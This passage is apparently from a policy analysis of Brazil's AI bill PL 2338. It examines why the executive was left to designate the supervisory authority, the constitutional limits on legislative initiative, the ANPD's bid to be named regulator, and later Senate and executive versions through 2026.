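The strongest sectoral objection was that a new authority would repeat work that better-informed regulators were already doing. The jurists responded with a duty to coordinate, supported by a permanent forum. This supplied the mechanism that Mendes had found missing in May and gives sector regulators a way to share their knowledge with the authority.

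It does much less to prevent duplication. Penalties could still overlap, so Yamaji's concern about *bis in idem* (being punished twice for the same act) remains. The jurists could have addressed this by letting the sector regulator act first and the AI authority step in only if that regulator failed to, or by requiring a joint investigation.

CIPL had recommended a similar forum, citing the United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. But CIPL wanted a forum so that existing regulators could supervise AI together without a new authority above them. The jurists combined the forum with a central authority, so their forum would have to deal with overlaps between existing regulators and those the new authority created.

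## Why the executive was left to name the authority, and what followed

The jurists and Pacheco both presented supervision as a way to make the law predictable and give companies legal certainty. But neither the jurists' explanatory statement nor Pacheco's justification explains why the executive should choose the supervisor. The most likely reason is constitutional, though the commission's members did not give it when they presented the text. Only the president may propose a law that creates a body of the federal executive, and a senator's bill that gives new duties to an existing body is also open to challenge.

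### What the members said

Mendes came closest to explaining the choice at the meeting of 1 December 2022. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she had listed the tasks that required an authority and was starting to say what the commission had therefore chosen when Cueva suspended the meeting for five minutes so she could recover her voice. When she returned, she promised to be quick, said they had opted for an authority designated by the executive, and moved on to sanctions. She may have dropped a sentence of explanation. Her list of tasks shows why the law needs an authority, but not why the executive should designate it.

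Five members of the commission, including Mendes and Bioni, discussed the bill with the Senate's temporary committee on AI on 17 October 2023. In the Senado Federal transcript, Mendes calls the design a hybrid system in which one authority coordinates the application of the law and the sector regulators also take part. This understates the central authority's powers, since the original bill also let it investigate and punish companies directly.

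Bioni rejected the idea that a coordinating authority was incompatible with decentralised regulation. He argued that companies, civil society and academia would have to take part in any reclassification of risks, so designating an authority would not create an easily captured regulatory monopoly. He also accepted that the bill could more clearly define the future regulator's duty to account for its actions. Nobody asked the five why the executive would choose the regulator, and none of them explained it.

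### The constitutional argument

Article 61, §1, II, "e" of the Constitution reserves to the president the initiative for laws that create or abolish ministries and other bodies of the public administration. Congress can amend or reject such a bill, but a senator cannot introduce it. If Pacheco's bill had created a national AI agency, that part would have had a defect of initiative (*vício de iniciativa*). The Supreme Court has long held that the president's signature does not cure this defect, so a company fined years later could still have challenged the agency's existence.

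The same problem had already arisen with the LGPD. In 2018 Congress passed a version that created the ANPD, and President Michel Temer vetoed those articles, saying Congress had no power to initiate them. He then created the authority himself by provisional measure, which has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute. Alves told the Senado Federal hearing that he had worked on the LGPD's passage as an adviser, so he and Doneda, one of its drafters, would have known how the ANPD was created.

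Giving new duties to an existing body is a harder case. Until 2001, article 61 also reserved laws on the "structure and duties" of executive bodies. A constitutional amendment removed those words that year, which suggests that Congress may now assign duties freely. But the same amendment added a reference to article 84, VI, which allows the president to organise the federal administration by decree if the decree does not increase spending or create or abolish a body. That reference can be read as still leaving the allocation of duties to the president.

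The Supreme Court has mostly taken the second view. In 2007, it struck down an Espírito Santo law that required the state finance department to enter debtors in credit registers (ADI 2.857). The state assembly had initiated the law, and the court held that only the governor could propose giving the department a new duty. The court applies the federal rules on initiative to the states too. In 2016, in a case about security cameras in Rio de Janeiro's schools (ARE 878.911), it allowed legislators to initiate laws that cost the executive money, so long as they do not deal with the structure of the executive or the duties of its bodies.

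A clause naming the ANPD and giving it the thirteen tasks in article 32 would have closely resembled the law that the court struck down in 2007. Defenders of the clause could have argued that the bill was only adding detail to an existing role, because the ANPD already dealt with automated decisions. That argument is convincing for explanations and impact assessments, but much less so for certifying high-risk systems, banning new uses of AI or helping to write the national AI strategy.

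The designation clause largely avoids the difficulty. Congress defines what an authority must do, and the president decides which body will do it, using an existing constitutional power over federal organisation. Presidents use this power routinely. For example, in *Decreto nº 10.474, de 26 de agosto de 2020* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2020), the president approved the ANPD's internal structure and senior posts under article 84, VI, "a" of the Constitution.

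A decree could have given the AI tasks to an existing body, but to create a new agency, or add many more staff to an old one, the president would still have had to send Congress a bill or issue a provisional measure. A strict critic might also object that a law ordering the president to assign thirteen tasks already interferes with how the executive organises itself, but that objection seems weaker because the president keeps the choice that article 84 protects.

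### What else was happening in 2022

The ANPD was the obvious candidate, and its legal status changed while the jurists were working. According to the justification of a later bill published by Senado Federal, Congress had created the ANPD in 2019 as part of the Presidency of the Republic, on the understanding that this status was temporary. Provisional Measure 1.124 turned it into an autarchy in June 2022, but the change became permanent only with Law 14.460 of 25 October 2022, five weeks before the commission's final vote.

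For most of the drafting period, the jurists could not be sure what kind of body the ANPD would be. If they had named it in the spring, they would have been asking an office of the Presidency to supervise the government's own use of AI. This helps explain why they might have started with an open clause, but not why they kept it, since Law 14.460 had settled the ANPD's status by 1 December.

There were also political reasons for caution. Brazil had elected a new president on 30 October who would not take office until January, so naming a body would have meant choosing one for the incoming government. Naming the ANPD would also have been awkward for Wimmer, an ANPD director, because a commission that included her and several other data protection specialists would have been recommending a large increase in the ANPD's powers. An open clause also made unanimity easier, because members who wanted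 the ANPD and members who wanted a new agency could both accept it. These explanations are conjecture about motives, whereas the constitutional argument would have applied whatever the members thought of the ANPD.

### Leaving the choice to the executive

Apart from constitutional safety, the best argument for an open clause is that the executive can choose the authority once it knows what the final law requires. It can compare the staff and budgets of several bodies and correct a bad choice without going back to Congress. Capacity was a concern at the ANPD, whose representative said at a Senate hearing recorded by Senado Federal that its team was still small for the challenge Brazil faced.

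But the clause would also have let the government choose who supervised its own use of AI. Even if a president designated an independent autarchy, the original text would have let a later decree move the AI tasks to another body. For example, a regulator that suspended the federal police's facial recognition system could have lost its AI mandate even if all its directors kept their posts.

In May 2024, ANPD staff proposed amendments to a later version of the bill in ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024). They wanted the law to define the competent authority as a body free from ministerial control, with administrative and financial autonomy and directors whom the government could not remove during their terms. They argued that these guarantees were especially important because the authority would regulate the public sector. Azevedo and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2023. Defining the authority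 this way would have excluded ministry departments but still let the president name it. The original bill could have included such a definition without raising a constitutional problem, or at least while raising a smaller one than naming the ANPD would have.

### Naming the ANPD

The ANPD argued for its own appointment within about two months of the bill's filing. Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023), in *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, compared the bill with the LGPD and found similar provisions on individual rights, impact assessments, incident reports and sanctions. They concluded that giving the job to a new regulator or another public body would fragment regulation and duplicate the ANPD's powers.

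Their most concrete example is the right to challenge an automated decision. Under the bill, a person could contest an AI system's output if it had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on her interests. Under article 20 of the LGPD, she can request a review of any decision that affects her interests and is based solely on automated processing of her personal data. A customer denied a loan by a bank's model might qualify under both laws or only one. If two authorities issued rules on these rights, the bank would have to reconcile them, and both authorities might punish it for the same conduct. Machado and colleagues expected such double punishment to end up in court.

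Some overlap would have been hard to avoid, because the LGPD gives the ANPD exclusive power to impose data protection sanctions. If another body had become the AI authority, the ANPD would still have dealt with many of the same companies. Machado and colleagues also cited a 2021 joint recommendation by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board that data protection authorities supervise AI in the European Union. This recommendation is weaker support than it seems, because both bodies were also recommending a larger role for their own field.

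The argument for naming the ANPD is strongest for systems that process personal data, such as those used in credit and recruitment. It is much weaker for AI that controls an electricity network, where the main danger is a blackout and the relevant expertise is in engineering. Naming the ANPD would remove the overlap between AI and data protection supervision, but it would not settle the ANPD's relations with other regulators. For example, a bank supervised by the ANPD for its use of AI would still be supervised by the Central Bank.

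Machado and colleagues wrote that the ANPD would be a key authority even if another body got the main role. The ANPD's next paper, Technical Note 16 of October 2023, was more direct, presenting the ANPD as the ideal central authority, according to the summary in Mondaq's *ANPD's compiled technical notes in 2023*.

### Creating a new body

The case for a specialised agency, which Hartmann had put to the commission, rests on the range of risks AI creates. A new agency could recruit engineers and safety specialists from the start, instead of adding them to an institution built around privacy. It would not have to divide its attention between two demanding laws, and the statute that created it could guarantee its independence.

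The ANPD's own history shows how long creating a new authority could take. Congress converted the measure creating the ANPD into law in July 2019, the president approved its structure in August 2020, and it became an autarchy only in June 2022. In a hearing that the Senado Federal recorded, the ANPD's representative said it had felt "na própria carne" (in its own flesh) what it meant to build an authority from nothing, and warned that creating one for each new technology would lead to conflicts.

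Pacheco also could not use his bill to create a new agency, because only the president could propose one. The jurists could have recommended that the government send a separate bill, but the AI law would then have depended on a second law that might never have passed. A new agency was the hardest of the three options to achieve in 2022, and business groups had opposed it.

### From a central authority to a coordinated system

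In April 2024, Gomes presented a substitute text that changed the authority's place in the system more than how it was chosen. The text set up the SIA, in which bodies such as Anatel and the Central Bank would keep responsibility for their own fields and a competent authority would coordinate them. The executive would still designate that authority, but the authority now had to have technical, decision-making and financial autonomy.

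This version helps test the explanations for the original clause. The ANPD had been an autarchy for nearly two years and was openly asking to be the AI regulator, yet Gomes still didn't name an authority. By then, uncertainty over the ANPD's status can't have been the reason. The reason could have been constitutional caution or a lack of agreement on the ANPD.

The text that the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 did name the ANPD. According to a legal opinion by Palma (2025), in *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA*, the ANPD coordinates the SIA, issues general rules on AI, and acts as the "residual regulator" for economic activities that have no specific regulator. The internet steering committee, CGI.br, welcomed both the choice of the ANPD and the decentralised structure around it.

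| Version | How the authority is chosen | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill, May 2023 | Executive designates it | Enforces the law as the central body |
| Gomes's substitute, April 2024 | Executive designates it, with autonomy required | Coordinates the SIA |
| Senate text, December 2024 | Law names the ANPD | Coordinates the SIA, issues general rules and covers fields without a regulator |
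| Executive's bill, December 2025 | Law names the ANPD | Issues general rules and covers fields without a regulator, under guidelines from a ministerial council |

Some senators thought that even this smaller role gave the ANPD too much power. Two amendments would have deleted its residual powers as an undue concentration of power. Gomes discusses them in *Complementação de Voto*, his last round of comments before the Senate's vote. He accepted them only in part, replying that the provisions filled a gap and did not overlap with anyone else's powers. Without them, AI in recruitment or ride-hailing might have had no regulator.

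Another amendment would have given national employers' confederations three seats in the SIA, to bring in knowledge of the market. Gomes rejected it because the SIA was meant to coordinate public bodies, not to represent different sectors of society. Two other changes favoured companies. The preliminary risk assessment, compulsory in the original bill, became a recommended practice, and regulators would have to give fuller reasons for adding a use of AI to the high-risk list. The second change partly provides the accountability that Bioni had wanted, but the first would leave regulators with less information about systems that companies did not consider risky.

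By naming the ANPD, the Senate took on the constitutional risk that the designation clause had avoided. The risk may still have been real. Senators may have considered it acceptable or expected the government to fix the defect.

### The executive's own bill

In December 2025, the government sent Congress its own bill on AI governance, PL 6.237/2025 (Baumert, 2025, *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*). CGI.br (2026) wrote in a technical note that the government had filed the bill to complement PL 2338 and avoid a defect of initiative.

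The ministers who proposed the bill argued that the executive should itself propose how it will organise to meet its new responsibilities. They made this argument after describing PL 2338's progress through Congress, in a memorandum reproduced in *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025). They didn't cite article 61, but their reasoning is close to the principle behind it. Together with CGI.br's reading, the memorandum shows that the constitutional problem mattered in practice by 2025. It is only indirect evidence of what the jurists were thinking in 2022.

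The bill keeps the name SIA but puts a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) at the top. The heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD would sit on it. After non-binding consultation with the ANPD and the sector regulators, the council would approve guidelines for them to implement. It could also require these regulators to consider updating the list of high-risk uses, and its guidelines would apply when they decided which companies to exempt from some duties.

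Within their own fields, the sector regulators would supervise companies, punish them and define new high-risk uses. The regulator for the bank with the credit-scoring model would probably be the Central Bank, if the executive included it in the system. The ANPD would still write binding general rules. The ANPD and the Central Bank could sign an agreement on how to divide their work, or investigate the bank together. This would settle much of what the original bill had left open about the division of powers between the central authority and the sector regulators, mostly in the sector regulators' favour.

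The arrangement is less reassuring on independence. Ministers could outnumber the ANPD by five to one on the council that sets the direction of AI regulation, and their ministries may use AI systems that the ANPD is supposed to check. The bill's specific clause on public bodies that use high-risk AI lets the ANPD ask for details and issue recommendations, which is much weaker than a power to suspend a system, although the ANPD's residual powers might reach some of these bodies. Critics of designation by decree were right to worry about independence, but naming the regulator in a statute does not make it independent, because the president can still keep considerable control over it.

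The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on PL 2338 by mid-2026. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported on 9 June that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said the deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate before moving forward. *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported on 16 July that Congress had postponed the vote until after that year's elections.
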